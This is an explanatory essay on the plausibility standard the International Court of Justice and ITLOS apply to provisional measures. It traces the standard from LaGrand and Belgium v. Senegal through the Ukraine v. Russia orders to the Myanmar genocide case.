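# The plausibility standard for provisional measures at the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea

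## What provisional measures are and what a state must show to get them

Provisional measures are binding orders that an international court makes while a case is pending, to protect the disputed rights until the judges can decide who holds them. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) compares them to preliminary injunctions in domestic law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN court for disputes between states, "indicates" such measures, while the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg "prescribes" them. Both courts need this power because their cases are slow, and a respondent can do a great deal in the meantime that no judgment can undo. The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar at the ICJ, for example, took seven years, from November 2019 to the judgment in November 2026.

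Under Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the treaty that governs the court, only states can be parties to a case. Individuals, companies and campaign groups can neither sue nor be sued there. The states in every contentious case must also have accepted the court's jurisdiction, according to the ICJ's public leaflet *The Court at a Glance* (2023). They can do so by referring a particular dispute to the court together, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the ICJ, or by depositing a general declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. A state that has done none of these things does not have to take part in a case, however grave the accusation. States often bring disputes about wars to the court under the Genocide Convention, partly because many states have accepted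 its dispute clause and far fewer have made a general declaration.

### The two treaty texts

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute gives the court the power to indicate provisional measures "which ought to be taken to preserve the respective rights of either party", if it considers that circumstances so require. The article's only other paragraph requires the court to notify the parties and the UN Security Council. The article sets no test, and the judges themselves developed the conditions that applicants now have to meet.

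The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) has more detailed rules on provisional measures than the ICJ's Statute. Article 290(1), in Part XV on the settlement of disputes, covers the ordinary situation, in which one court will hear the whole case. Once that court finds that, prima facie, it has jurisdiction, it may prescribe the measures it considers appropriate to preserve the parties' rights, as under Article 41 of the Statute, or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". The second ground has no counterpart in the Statute. An applicant that relies on it can point to damage to the sea itself, without having to describe that damage as an injury to its own rights.

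Paragraph 5 deals with a gap that the Convention's own system creates. States that join UNCLOS may choose among several courts for their disputes. If the two sides have chosen differently, or one of them has not chosen at all, the dispute goes by default to an Annex VII tribunal, a panel of arbitrators that the parties set up for the one case. On the day the applicant files, that panel does not exist, and nobody is there to make an urgent order. The parties then have two weeks from the request to agree on a court for the interim question, failing which ITLOS takes it. (Where the dispute concerns activities on the international seabed, a special chamber of ITLOS does so instead.)

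Under paragraph 5, ITLOS must judge whether an arbitral tribunal that does not yet exist "would have jurisdiction". It must also find that the urgency of the situation requires an order, a condition that paragraph 1 does not spell out. ITLOS will never hear the merits, the stage at which judges decide on full evidence whether anyone broke the law. Once formed, the arbitral tribunal can modify, revoke or affirm the measures ITLOS has prescribed.

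Article 290 also requires a party's request and an opportunity for both sides to be heard before measures are ordered, whereas the ICJ can order them on its own initiative. Paragraph 6 obliges the parties to comply promptly. Article 41 does not expressly require compliance, so for more than fifty years it was unclear whether the ICJ's orders were binding.

### Why the ICJ's orders bind

Before 2001 the ICJ had avoided saying whether states had to obey its provisional measures, and states took advantage of this. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001), a note published a few months after the court answered the question, lists orders from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993 that states disregarded, including the one in the Tehran hostages case.

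The answer came in a death penalty case. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German nationals who had lived in the United States since childhood. Police in Arizona arrested them in 1982 over an attempted bank robbery that left the bank's manager dead, and two years later an Arizona court sentenced both to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the American authorities to tell the brothers without delay that they could contact the German consulate, but nobody did. They learned of the right from other sources and alerted the consulate in 1992. By then, an American procedural rule barred them from challenging their convictions over the failure to inform them.

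Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on 24 February 1999. According to *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, Germany filed its case and a request for provisional measures on the evening of 2 March, about 27 hours before the execution of Karl's brother Walter. The next day the court indicated that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the final decision, but Arizona executed him that same day.

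Germany continued the case and added a claim that the United States had breached the order itself. The United States replied that the order was not binding. The English text of Article 41 of the Statute refers to measures that the court may "indicate", that "ought" to be taken and that it has "suggested", words that do not sound mandatory. The French text, however, has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken", and the two versions have equal authority. When a treaty's authentic texts diverge, the rule is to adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The court applied that rule and reasoned that the Statute's purpose is to let it settle disputes by binding decisions. A power to protect rights until judgment would serve that purpose badly if a party could lawfully destroy those rights in the meantime, so the court concluded that its orders were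 binding. It found support in a principle stated in 1939 by its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, that parties to a pending case must abstain from steps that would prejudice the execution of the eventual decision.

By thirteen votes to two, the court held that the United States had breached the order. The order required American officials to try to keep Walter LaGrand alive, though not to guarantee that he would live, and the court faulted them for failing to take steps they could have taken. It was fairly lenient about the consequences. Germany had asked only for a declaration of breach, and the court remarked that if Germany had claimed compensation, it would have taken into account the extreme time pressure and the unsettled state of the law.

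The International Court of Justice's press release *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001) described the LaGrand ruling that provisional measures are binding as a first in the court's history. Since then, a state that ignores provisional measures commits a separate wrong, whatever the court later decides about the underlying treaty. The ruling also made mistaken orders more harmful. When orders were arguably only advice, a generous test did little damage to a respondent that turned out to be innocent, but a binding order restrains that respondent for years. Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* links LaGrand to the stricter conditions of the next two decades. That seems right, but LaGrand cannot be the only cause, because Beamguard also traces the court's closer look at jurisdiction to cases about the use of force that states had begun before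 the judgment.

### The conditions

The ICJ takes the conditions in this order:

1. **Prima facie jurisdiction.** Some treaty or declaration must appear, on a first look, to give the court power over the dispute.
2. **Plausible rights.** The rights that the applicant claims must be at least plausible, which is less than showing that they exist or that the respondent has breached them.
3. **Link.** The measures requested must serve to protect those same rights.
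4. **Irreparable prejudice.** The rights must face harm that a later judgment or compensation could not put right.
5. **Urgency.** There must be a real and imminent risk that the harm will occur before the final decision.

Plausibility is the newest of the five conditions, introduced by the court in 2009 (Lando 2018, *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*). An applicant has to satisfy all five, so the ICJ can refuse a request once it finds that one is not met, and it does. It discussed only risk and urgency when it turned down Nicaragua's request against Germany and Mexico's against Ecuador, and only plausibility in a case between Equatorial Guinea and France. Beamguard objects that this selective approach leaves states unsure of the court's reasoning. The approach is logically sound, but it makes the test harder to learn from the cases,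 because a refusal often gives no information about the conditions the court skipped.

The requirement of prima facie jurisdiction protects the principle of consent, since the court should not give orders to a state that never accepted its authority. But a full argument about jurisdiction can take a year or more, and by then the harm may be done. As a compromise, the court asks whether the provisions the applicant invokes *appear* to offer a basis on which it could found its jurisdiction.

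Where the applicant relies on a dispute clause in a treaty, the judges check provisionally that the treaty binds both states, that the two disagree about it, and that any steps the clause requires first, such as negotiation, seem to have happened. Most of the argument, though, tends to be about whether the acts complained of appear capable of falling within the treaty. In 2016 Equatorial Guinea asked the ICJ to stop French criminal proceedings against its vice-president, relying in part on the UN convention against organised crime. The court found no prima facie jurisdiction under that convention. It thought the dispute was really about a vice-president's immunity under customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, which the convention's dispute clause did not cover.

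According to Beamguard, the test for prima facie jurisdiction has become stricter. In the Anglo-Iranian Oil case of 1951, the respondent had to show that jurisdiction was manifestly lacking, whereas by Georgia v. Russia in 2008 the applicant had to supply a basis for it. This chronology is probably too neat, since the ICJ was already using the modern formula in its Nuclear Tests orders of 1973. The change is more likely in how carefully the judges apply that formula.

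The court's initial view of its jurisdiction can still be wrong. It indicated measures in Anglo-Iranian Oil and a year later held that it had no jurisdiction. The same happened in Georgia v. Russia, where Georgia invoked the convention against racial discrimination over the fighting of August 2008. The court was provisionally satisfied that the alleged acts could contravene the convention and indicated measures. In 2011, after full argument, it dismissed the case because Georgia had not first tried to negotiate under the convention, and the order lapsed. In March 2022 the court ordered measures for Ukraine against Russia, but it later found that two of Ukraine's core claims lay outside its jurisdiction. A respondent can therefore be bound for years by an order based on a claim that the court had no jurisdiction to decide.

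Lando notes that the enquiries into prima facie jurisdiction and plausibility can overlap, even though their thresholds may differ. Asking whether the alleged acts could fall within a treaty is close to asking whether they could breach a right under it.

The link requirement follows from the wording of Article 41. Provisional measures exist to preserve the rights in dispute, so the court has no power to order a measure that preserves something else, however sensible. The ICJ applied this rule in 1990, when Guinea-Bissau brought a case against Senegal to have an arbitral award on their maritime boundary declared void. Guinea-Bissau asked the court to order both states to keep out of the disputed waters in the meantime. The court refused because the case concerned only the award's validity. A judgment would not have decided who owned the waters, so the measure would have protected rights that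 were not before the court.

An applicant therefore has to plan its request for provisional measures when it drafts the main claim, because any conduct it wants stopped early in the case must threaten a right that it is asking the court to uphold in the final judgment. Judges can disagree about how closely the measure must be linked to that right. In LaGrand, Germany's claim was about consular assistance and the measure was a stay of execution. The majority saw no problem with this. Judge Oda, dissenting, saw no link between the missed notification and the death sentence, and thought that the court had protected an individual with a power meant to protect the rights of states.

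### Procedure and proof

A state can ask for measures at any point in a case, though most do so on the day they file. The International Court of Justice's *Rules of Court* (1978) require the request to set out the reasons for it, the measures sought and the likely consequences of a refusal. The request takes priority over all other cases, and if the judges are not sitting they must convene at once. Before the hearing, the court's president can call on the parties to act in a way that would allow an order to have effect. The judges can indicate measures other than those requested, or direct measures at the applicant itself. A state whose request is rejected may make a new one if it has new facts.

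The process usually takes weeks. South Africa filed its case against Israel on 29 December 2023, and the court heard both sides on 11 and 12 January 2024 and issued its order on 26 January. Beamguard treats a one-day hearing as the norm, which slightly understates the length (The Gambia and Myanmar had three days). But Beamguard is right that states accept the court's jurisdiction on the understanding that it will bind them after a complete exchange of evidence, and that an interim order binds them long before that.

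The evidence at this stage is thin. The Rules allow counsel and the bench to question witnesses and experts, but usually nobody testifies at a hearing on provisional measures. Counsel argue from documents, such as UN reports and official statements, and the other side has only days to answer them. Under Practice Direction XI, a standing instruction that Lando quotes, parties should not enter into the merits "beyond what is strictly necessary".

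In LaGrand, the court made its order within a day and without hearing the United States. Two years later, Judge Buergenthal wrote that the factual claims Germany had used to justify its last-minute filing did not survive scrutiny, although the court could not have known that at the time. Such an order would be hard to defend under UNCLOS, because Article 290 requires that the parties first have a chance to be heard.

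The standard of proof is much higher at the merits stage. For charges as grave as genocide, the ICJ requires evidence that is "fully conclusive", and its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia also required that the court itself be fully convinced that the allegations were clearly established. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026), its judgment of 19 November in The Gambia's case, found that Myanmar had committed genocide. AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) reported that this was the first such finding against a state in the court's 80 years. A judgment of this kind ends the case and cannot be appealed, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explained beforehand. The interim order of January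 2020 had not decided whether Myanmar was guilty, and the court could have changed or withdrawn it at any time.

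## What it means for a right to be plausible

The ICJ will protect a right before judgment only if the right is at least plausible, but it has never defined the word. Judges and scholars have read it in two ways. The weaker reading, legal plausibility, requires only that the right might exist in law. The stronger reading, factual plausibility, also requires some evidence that the respondent's conduct could breach that right. The difference matters most to an applicant with a clear treaty right but weak evidence of a breach, who may fail only under the stronger reading.

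### Where the requirement came from

In 2006 Argentina asked the court to make Uruguay suspend its permits for pulp mills on the river between them. The two states disagreed about whether Uruguay could authorise the mills without Argentina's consent. The court did not go into that disagreement and refused the request because Argentina had not shown an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Judge Bennouna, in *Separate opinion of Judge Bennouna*, asked whether the court should have used the occasion to decide if it must sometimes check, at first sight, that the claimed right exists. (Judges write separate opinions when they accept a decision but want to give reasons of their own.)

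His colleague Ronny Abraham tried to answer the question in *Separate opinion of Judge Abraham* (2006). He argued against the view, which he thought perhaps most writers held, that the court should avoid the merits by assuming for the time being that the applicant's rights exist and asking only whether they are in danger. Abraham thought this impossible, because a request for measures always involves the rights of two states. Uruguay had at least the right of any sovereign state to act as it chooses within international law. An order to stop building would take that freedom away for years, and the court could hardly justify this by assuming that Argentina was right.

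Abraham based his argument on LaGrand, which held that provisional measures are binding. A respondent could decide whether to follow a recommendation by considering the strength of its own case, but it had to obey a binding order. Abraham argued that the court therefore had to carry out "some minimum review" of whether the claimed rights existed and were in danger of violation. He noted that the European Communities' court and many national courts already required *fumus boni juris*, literally the smoke of a good right, before they would grant interim relief.

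Abraham saw a wide range of possible standards for this review. At the strict end, an applicant might have to show a particular degree of probability that it holds the right and that the respondent is likely to infringe it. He doubted that the court needed to go so far. At the lenient end, it might be enough that the right is not patently non-existent and that a breach cannot manifestly be ruled out. He called the differences between these positions subtleties, as long as the applicant's arguments were serious. In his own summary, he asked for a plausible case that the right exists, a reasonable argument that the respondent's conduct is injuring it or is about to, and urgency. The second requirement concerns the respondent's conduct, so both readings of plausibility have some basis in his opinion.

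The International Court of Justice adopted the word "plausible" in its order in *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2009). Belgium wanted Senegal either to try Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture or to extradite him. Habré was under house arrest in Senegal, and Senegal's president had suggested in interviews that he might send Habré away if nobody paid for a trial. Belgium asked the court to make Senegal keep him there. The judges wrote that they should use their power to order provisional measures only if the rights asserted are "at least plausible". Belgium's rights met this standard because they rested on "a possible interpretation" of the UN Convention against Torture. The judges did not decide whether that interpretation was correct or whether Belgium was entitled to bring the claim.

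The plausibility finding did not change the result in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2009). The International Court of Justice refused the measures by 13 votes to one, after Senegal formally promised to keep Habré in the country while the case was pending. The court stated the new plausibility condition in one sentence, under a heading about the link between rights and measures, and gave no reason for adding it.

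### The complaints of 2011

The next request came from Costa Rica, which claimed Isla Portillos, a wetland at the mouth of the San Juan River. It accused Nicaragua of cutting a channel through the area, and Nicaragua replied that it had only cleared an existing one. The court found Costa Rica's title to the land plausible and said it did not have to decide whether Nicaragua's competing title was plausible too. Most of the measures had broad support among the judges, but several were unhappy with the word "plausible".

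According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Koroma*, the plausibility criterion seemed to have "appeared out of nowhere". The International Court of Justice had cited no precedent for it in its 2009 order in *Belgium v. Senegal* and had not acknowledged that it was new. Koroma also objected to the English word "plausible", which can describe an argument that sounds true but is false. He understood that the French word, used in the order's authoritative text, has no such negative sense. Applicants had previously needed to show a threat to an existing right, and Koroma worried that requiring only a plausible right sounded like a lower standard and might invite specious claims.

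Koroma also could not tell whether the law or the facts had to be plausible. In Belgium's case, the court had asked whether the convention could give Belgium the right it claimed, which is a question of law. But nobody doubts that states have a right to sovereignty over their own territory, so Koroma thought that when the court called Costa Rica's title plausible, it must have been assessing the factual claim that this particular land was Costa Rica's. He wanted a test that would stop states from bringing hopeless cases just to freeze the other side's activities, but he also wanted the court to say what the test was and why it needed one.

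In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sepúlveda-Amor*, the judge saw an "urgent need" for a more precise standard that settles whether a state must show that its right possibly exists or that it probably does. Lawyers who do not know how much they have to show will argue as much of the merits as they can, filling an urgent hearing with matters that belong to the final stage. He suspected that the vagueness had already affected the outcome. The court kept both states' personnel out of the disputed area, but allowed Costa Rica alone to send civilian staff to protect the wetland. He wondered whether the judges had quietly expected Costa Rica to win.

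Judge Greenwood was much less troubled. In *Declaration of Judge Greenwood* (International Court of Justice, 2011), he thought that "arguable" would have served equally well. The applicant had to offer more than assertion but less than proof, by showing a reasonable possibility that its right exists in law and that the court will find that it applies to the case. This is the most useful gloss that any judge offered in 2011, because a right can exist and still have nothing to do with what the respondent did. But "reasonable possibility" is hardly more precise than "plausible" as a measure of how strong the case must be.

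### One order, two claims

Lando defines the two readings as follows. A right is legally plausible if it might have a basis in a treaty or in customary law, and if the applicant might hold it. It is factually plausible if, in addition, the respondent's conduct is of a kind that could breach the right and the evidence suggests that it may have done so. When a treaty in force between the two states plainly grants the right, the applicant can show legal plausibility simply by pointing to the text. Legal plausibility is harder to show when the right comes from custom or from a contested reading of a treaty.

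Ukraine's 2017 request against Russia shows the difference, because the Court reached different results on its two claims in the same order. The claim about the war in eastern Ukraine relied on the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, and the claim about Crimea relied on the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. Both states had joined both treaties, so both claims would presumably have passed if legal plausibility had been enough.

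Ukraine based its terrorism-financing claim on Article 18, which obliges states to cooperate in preventing the offences defined in Article 2. A person commits such an offence by providing or collecting funds, which include assets of every kind, while intending or knowing that they will go towards a terrorist act. Where the act is an attack on civilians, the attacker must intend to kill or seriously injure them, and the purpose must be to intimidate a population or to compel a government or an international organisation. Ukraine listed the bombing of a peaceful march in Kharkiv, the bombardment of Mariupol, attacks on two other towns, and the shooting-down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. It also had international monitors' reports of convoys of tanks and heavy artillery crossing the border from Russia.

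In *Application of the ICSFT and CERD* (2017), Russia argued that civilians had died in indiscriminate shelling by both sides, which was a matter for the laws of war, and that the reports Ukraine relied on never described the attacks as terrorism. In its order of 19 April, the International Court of Justice accepted that the attacks had killed and injured many civilians. But it also needed "sufficient reasons" to think that the other elements of the terrorism-financing offence were present, including intention or knowledge and the purpose of intimidation. Ukraine's evidence did not provide a sufficient basis for finding these elements plausible, so the claim failed. Evidence of convoys suggested that weapons had crossed the border, but there was little evidence of what the suppliers knew or intended.

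Earlier in the same order, the court had found that at least some of these allegations appeared capable of falling within the terrorism-financing convention. That was enough for prima facie jurisdiction, but plausibility required evidence, and the court found Ukraine's insufficient.

For the racial-discrimination claim, the judges similarly asked whether the acts Ukraine complained of could plausibly be racial discrimination within the meaning of the treaty. They found that Russia's ban on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and the alleged restrictions on Ukrainian-language education could be. The court ordered Russia to stop limiting the Tatars' ability to keep their representative institutions, including the Mejlis, and to make education in Ukrainian available. Ukraine had also asked for a measure on the disappearance of individual Crimean Tatars, but the court did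 not include the disappearances among the acts that could plausibly be discrimination and ordered nothing specific about them.

The court gave little explanation of why it found Ukraine's racial discrimination claim plausible. On the risk of harm, it cited reports by the UN human rights office and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe on the ban on the Mejlis and the decline of teaching in Ukrainian. Both were observable and affected an ethnic community as such. The treaty also covers laws that have the effect of creating racial discrimination, so Ukraine needed less evidence of anyone's state of mind. Russia offered a non-discriminatory explanation for the ban, which was that its courts had imposed it for reasons of security and public order. The court left that explanation for the merits, although it had required Ukraine to produce evidence of intention or knowledge for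 its other claim.

Judge Hisashi Owada agreed that Ukraine should get no measures on terrorism financing, but thought the majority had refused them for the wrong reason. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada*, he distinguished prima facie jurisdiction and plausibility, which set the legal limits of the court's power, from irreparable harm and urgency, which belong to its discretion. He wanted a low bar for plausibility, because a court that calls a claimed right implausible comes close to rejecting the case before the applicant has had a proper chance to prove it. Ukraine's rights were at least arguable, he wrote, and nobody should have expected conclusive evidence of intention or knowledge so early.

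Owada would instead have refused the measures for lack of a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice. In his view, it was uncertain who was sending money and weapons and for what purpose, and the court could consider that uncertainty when judging risk. He also thought the harm would not be irreparable, because Ukraine could still demand Russia's cooperation later. His approach would have avoided assessing the claim's prospects, but his point about irreparability is hard to accept. Ukraine wanted cooperation to prevent attacks, and cooperation that began years later could not save people killed in the meantime.

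### Did the test become stricter?

Lando argues that up to 2014 the ICJ required only legal plausibility, meaning a legal basis for the claimed right, and that it moved to the stronger reading in 2016. The court found a legal basis for Costa Rica's and Nicaragua's rights to be free from cross-border environmental harm, and for Nicaragua's right to receive an environmental impact assessment. In 2014, after Australia had seized documents from Timor-Leste's lawyer during an arbitration between the two states, the court held that a right to confidential communication with counsel "might be derived" from the sovereign equality of states. Australia disputed that such a right existed, but the court needed only to find a principle from which it might follow.

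On this account, the change came with Equatorial Guinea's case against France. The treaty on diplomatic relations protects embassy buildings from search, and the question was whether a building on the avenue Foch in Paris was an embassy. The judges noted that Equatorial Guinea claimed to have used the building as an embassy since October 2011, and that France acknowledged that some embassy services appeared to have moved there from the summer of 2012. Lando considers this the court's first finding of fact in assessing plausibility. Ukraine's case followed in April 2017, and India's request on behalf of Kulbhushan Jadhav came a month later. Pakistan had sentenced Jadhav, an Indian, to death without allowing him contact with Indian consular officials.

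Of these three cases, only Ukraine's is strong evidence for Lando's argument. Pakistan accepted that it had arrested, tried and sentenced Jadhav, and France accepted part of what Equatorial Guinea said about the building, so the court's mention of those facts does not show that it required proof of them. The court also did not resolve some of the hardest points, including Pakistan's argument that the treaty on consular relations does not cover people accused of espionage. If Koroma was right that the court had assessed a factual claim in 2011, its earlier practice was not purely legal. Lando concedes that the order on Isla Portillos is not entirely clear on this point, and that the reason for the later change is also unclear.

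The orders since then vary in how closely the judges examined the claimed rights. In 2018, when Iran challenged American sanctions under an old treaty of friendship, the judges considered the exceptions that the United States invoked before deciding which of Iran's rights were plausible. This was a fuller review than in any order available to Lando. In The Gambia's case against Myanmar, they relied on the findings of a UN fact-finding mission. In March 2022, by contrast, they accepted as plausible Ukraine's claim that the Genocide Convention gave it a right not to be invaded based on a false accusation of genocide, although this reading of the treaty was debatable.

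The November 2023 order against Syria is even harder to reconcile with a steady rise. Canada and the Netherlands accused Syria of systematic torture in its prisons. Syria wrote to the court that their rights could not be plausible without specific evidence of acts of torture, but the court decided plausibility on the law. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Plausibility test in the Recent Provisional Measures Orders*, the judges found that the two applicants had a plausible right to Syria's compliance with the duties that each party to the Convention against Torture owes to all the others. They turned to the reports of the UN commission of inquiry on Syria when they considered the risk of harm.

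Lando was right that the court can require evidence of a breach, but the orders do not show that it always does. It seems most likely to do so when the treaty's definition includes a fact that outsiders cannot easily observe, such as a person's knowledge or intent. Even then, the amount of evidence it requires varies, as the genocide cases against Myanmar and Israel show.

### Plausibility and its neighbours

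Courts and arbitrators use several other phrases to describe the strength of a case at the interim stage. The table lists them with plausibility, from least to most demanding. The order in the middle is approximate because judges disagree about it.

| Standard | What the applicant has to show | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not patently non-existent | Nothing obvious rules out the right or its breach | Abraham's lenient version |
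| Plausible | The right might exist and, on the stronger reading, some evidence suggests that the respondent could be breaching it | ICJ orders since 2009 |
| Serious question to be tried | The claim deserves a trial, after which the judge weighs the convenience of each side | English courts |
| Reasonable possibility | There is a reasonable chance that the right exists and applies, or that the claim will succeed | Greenwood, and the UN's model arbitration rules of 2010 |
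| Prima facie case | The evidence would establish the right if nobody answered it | An option that Koroma suggested |
| Likely to succeed | The applicant will probably win at trial | American federal courts |

A state whose case is probably weaker than its opponent's can still have a plausible right, but it could not meet the American standard. That standard suits a judge who has sworn statements from both sides, and perhaps live witnesses, better than it suits the ICJ, which has limited evidence at this stage. An English judge may grant an order on a weaker case than an American judge could, but must then compare what each side stands to lose. The ICJ's conditions don't include a separate comparison of this kind, so a low threshold is riskier for the respondent there than in an English court.

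The term "prima facie" causes confusion because the ICJ also uses it for jurisdiction. Owada thought that plausibility must be easier to show than a prima facie case on the merits, and that the judges had deliberately chosen a different word from the one they use for jurisdiction. Lando suggests that plausibility is probably harder for an applicant to show at the ICJ than prima facie jurisdiction. He notes that the court found prima facie jurisdiction lacking only three times between 1957 and 2018, but rejected a claim as implausible within eight years of introducing the plausibility test. These numbers are too small to prove much. The terrorism-financing claim is better evidence for his view, because it passed the jurisdiction test but failed the plausibility test. Lando's view is compatible with Owada's, since Owada was comparing plausibility with a full prima facie case on the merits.

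Owada came closest to giving plausibility a numerical threshold. He reasoned that if "plausible" meant more than 50 per cent likely, finding Costa Rica's title to Isla Portillos plausible would have implied that Nicaragua's was not, because the two could not both own the land. But the court had expressly left Nicaragua's title open, so he concluded that a probability of 50 per cent or less could be enough. Lando notes that this argument fits only disputes in which both sides claim the same right. It also depends on the court having left Nicaragua's title open, and judges often leave a point undecided because they do not need to decide it.

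The ICJ has never explained why it does not express plausibility as a percentage, but there are good reasons not to. If it announced a 40 per cent chance that a state had committed genocide, people would treat this as a provisional verdict. The evidence at this stage also could not support such a figure. A vague word lets judges who apply different thresholds support the same order, but it leaves states unsure what the threshold is, as Sepúlveda-Amor described.

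### Objections to the test

Owada objected mainly that a strict plausibility test prejudges the merits. In its 2017 order, the Court had examined whether the elements of an offence were present, and he thought this required analysing the evidence well beyond what suits the interim stage. Dugard had already given the best answer in 2011 in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, when he sat in Costa Rica's case as a judge appointed for that dispute only. He wrote that some consideration of the merits is unavoidable in practice, because it cannot be enough for a state merely to assert its right. A court that refuses to consider the merits favours the applicant, because it restrains the respondent on the applicant's word.

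Lando adds that an interim view on plausible rights need not bind anyone later, because the court can change its mind, as it did about jurisdiction in Anglo-Iranian Oil. He also checked whether the stronger test had slowed the proceedings down, as Sepúlveda-Amor's warning would suggest. Under that test, India got its order in ten days, Equatorial Guinea in a little over two months and Ukraine in about three. Belgium had waited slightly longer than Ukraine under the weaker test. The three later cases show no sign of delay, though they are a small sample.

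These replies are more convincing when the court grants provisional measures than when it refuses them. When the court finds a claimed right implausible for lack of evidence, it publicly indicates that the applicant has not yet made even a modest case, which can damage the applicant long before trial. In its 2017 order, the court limited this effect by stating that both parties still had to comply with the terrorism-financing convention. Ukraine also kept its claim and could look for better evidence.

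A more common complaint is inconsistency. Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade wrote that everyone seemed free to interpret plausibility as they liked, because the majority had never explained what it meant. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an 'Unfortunate Invention'* (2024), a post by two law students, quotes him with approval and finds no uniform definition in the court's orders on genocide. The strongest example may be the 2017 order, in which the judges told Ukraine that its evidence was insufficient without explaining what kind of evidence would have been enough.

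Some of the variation arises because respondents raise different arguments and the court answers the ones it hears. The judges discuss law if Australia says that a right does not exist, and evidence if Russia says that an attack was not terrorism. Treaties also define wrongs differently, and EJIL: Talk! notes that the judges regularly start from the treaty's definition, whether of torture, racial discrimination or genocide. It also notes that they have accepted findings which UN investigators made on "reasonable grounds to believe", so future applicants now know what sort of material helps.

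But this does not explain the response to Syria, which did contest the evidence and was answered by the court on the law. A state may also know which documents to bring without knowing how strong they have to be. Judge ad hoc Claus Kress made a similar point in Myanmar's case in 2020, calling the plausibility requirement firmly anchored in the court's case law but still difficult to describe with precision. The orders up to the end of 2023 did not remove that difficulty.

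The students propose their own checklist, which covers the imminence of harm, the relative strength of the two states, the effects on third parties, and aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the respondent's conduct. Almost all of these factors concern how bad the situation is and who would suffer. A small state facing a much stronger neighbour may need protection more urgently, but its size doesn't affect whether the right it claims exists. The checklist would make the judges' discretion more orderly, but it doesn't define plausibility.

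Cançado Trindade wanted to drop plausibility altogether in cases about the protection of people. He proposed that judges instead consider human vulnerability, which Völkerrechtsblog describes as a test of the gravity of the situation, its urgency and the possibility of further irreparable harm. The test is appealing in a case like eastern Ukraine, where civilians were dying and needed protection whether or not Ukraine could show what an arms supplier intended. Ukraine's request would have had a much better chance under this test.

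The difficulty is the one Abraham raised in 2006. People may be in terrible danger from something that the treaty before the court does not prohibit, or from someone other than the respondent. Their vulnerability is a reason for somebody to act, but the court can order a state to act only on the basis of a legal duty it might owe. The test would also help little in a dispute over an embassy building or seized legal papers. Peters, a scholar the students cite, suggests a compromise in which the judges would assess the victims' vulnerability in light of how plausible the alleged crimes are.

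The ICJ already gives vulnerability some weight when it assesses the risk of irreparable prejudice, which it does after assessing plausibility. In 2017, after finding the racial-discrimination claim plausible, it observed that Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea "appear to remain vulnerable" and counted this towards the risk of irreparable prejudice. It never considered the risk to civilians in eastern Ukraine, because it had already found the claim made on their behalf implausible.

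## Plausibility when the claim depends on intent: the Myanmar and Gaza genocide cases

Genocide is unusually hard to prove because its legal definition depends on a state of mind. The Genocide Convention lists five acts, such as killing members of a group or deliberately inflicting living conditions meant to destroy it. They are genocide only if the people responsible intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". An army that shells civilians indiscriminately, or terrorises them until they flee, may be committing war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the Convention gives the ICJ no power to judge those. A state therefore loses its main claim if it cannot show intent, regardless of the death toll.

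In 2017 the International Court of Justice refused to order provisional measures on Ukraine's terrorism-financing claim because Ukraine had offered too little evidence of intent. By the same reasoning, a state that alleges genocide should need some evidence of intent to obtain provisional measures. The Court has since ordered measures to protect the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Palestinians in Gaza without saying how much evidence of intent it requires.

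### Myanmar: the order of January 2020

The Rohingya are a mostly stateless Muslim people in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In October 2016, and on a larger scale from August 2017, Myanmar's security forces carried out what they called "clearance operations" there. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a West African state, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in November 2019. It had suffered no harm itself, but each party to the Convention owes its duties to all the others, and the Court found prima facie that this gave The Gambia the right to sue.

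The International Court of Justice's *Order of 23 January 2020* (2020) relied mainly on the reports of a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council. *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Barak* (Barak, 2024) notes that the mission worked for two years, interviewed 400 victims and eyewitnesses, and analysed satellite images, photographs and videos. In 2018 the mission reported reasonable grounds to conclude that serious crimes against the Rohingya, including genocide, warranted investigation and prosecution.

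The mission also concluded on reasonable grounds that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present. It wrote that the actions of those who organised the attacks read as "a veritable check-list", citing the stripping of rights, dehumanising rhetoric, methodical planning, mass killing and mass displacement. The judges also had before them a UN General Assembly resolution that expressed grave concern at these findings. At the hearing, Myanmar's delegation, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, conceded that it could not rule out that its soldiers had used disproportionate force or had failed to distinguish fighters from civilians.

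Myanmar argued that The Gambia's claim had to be plausible, and that a plausible claim of genocide must include evidence of intent. It did not contest the rights The Gambia asserted. Because the accusation was so grave, Myanmar wanted the judges to ask whether it was plausible that genocidal intent was the only inference they could draw from the evidence. If the evidence allowed another explanation, the claim would fail. This was essentially the test for the final judgment with "plausible" added. The Gambia replied that applying it would amount to deciding the merits, and that genocidal intent could still be plausibly inferred even if some of the acts might also be other crimes.

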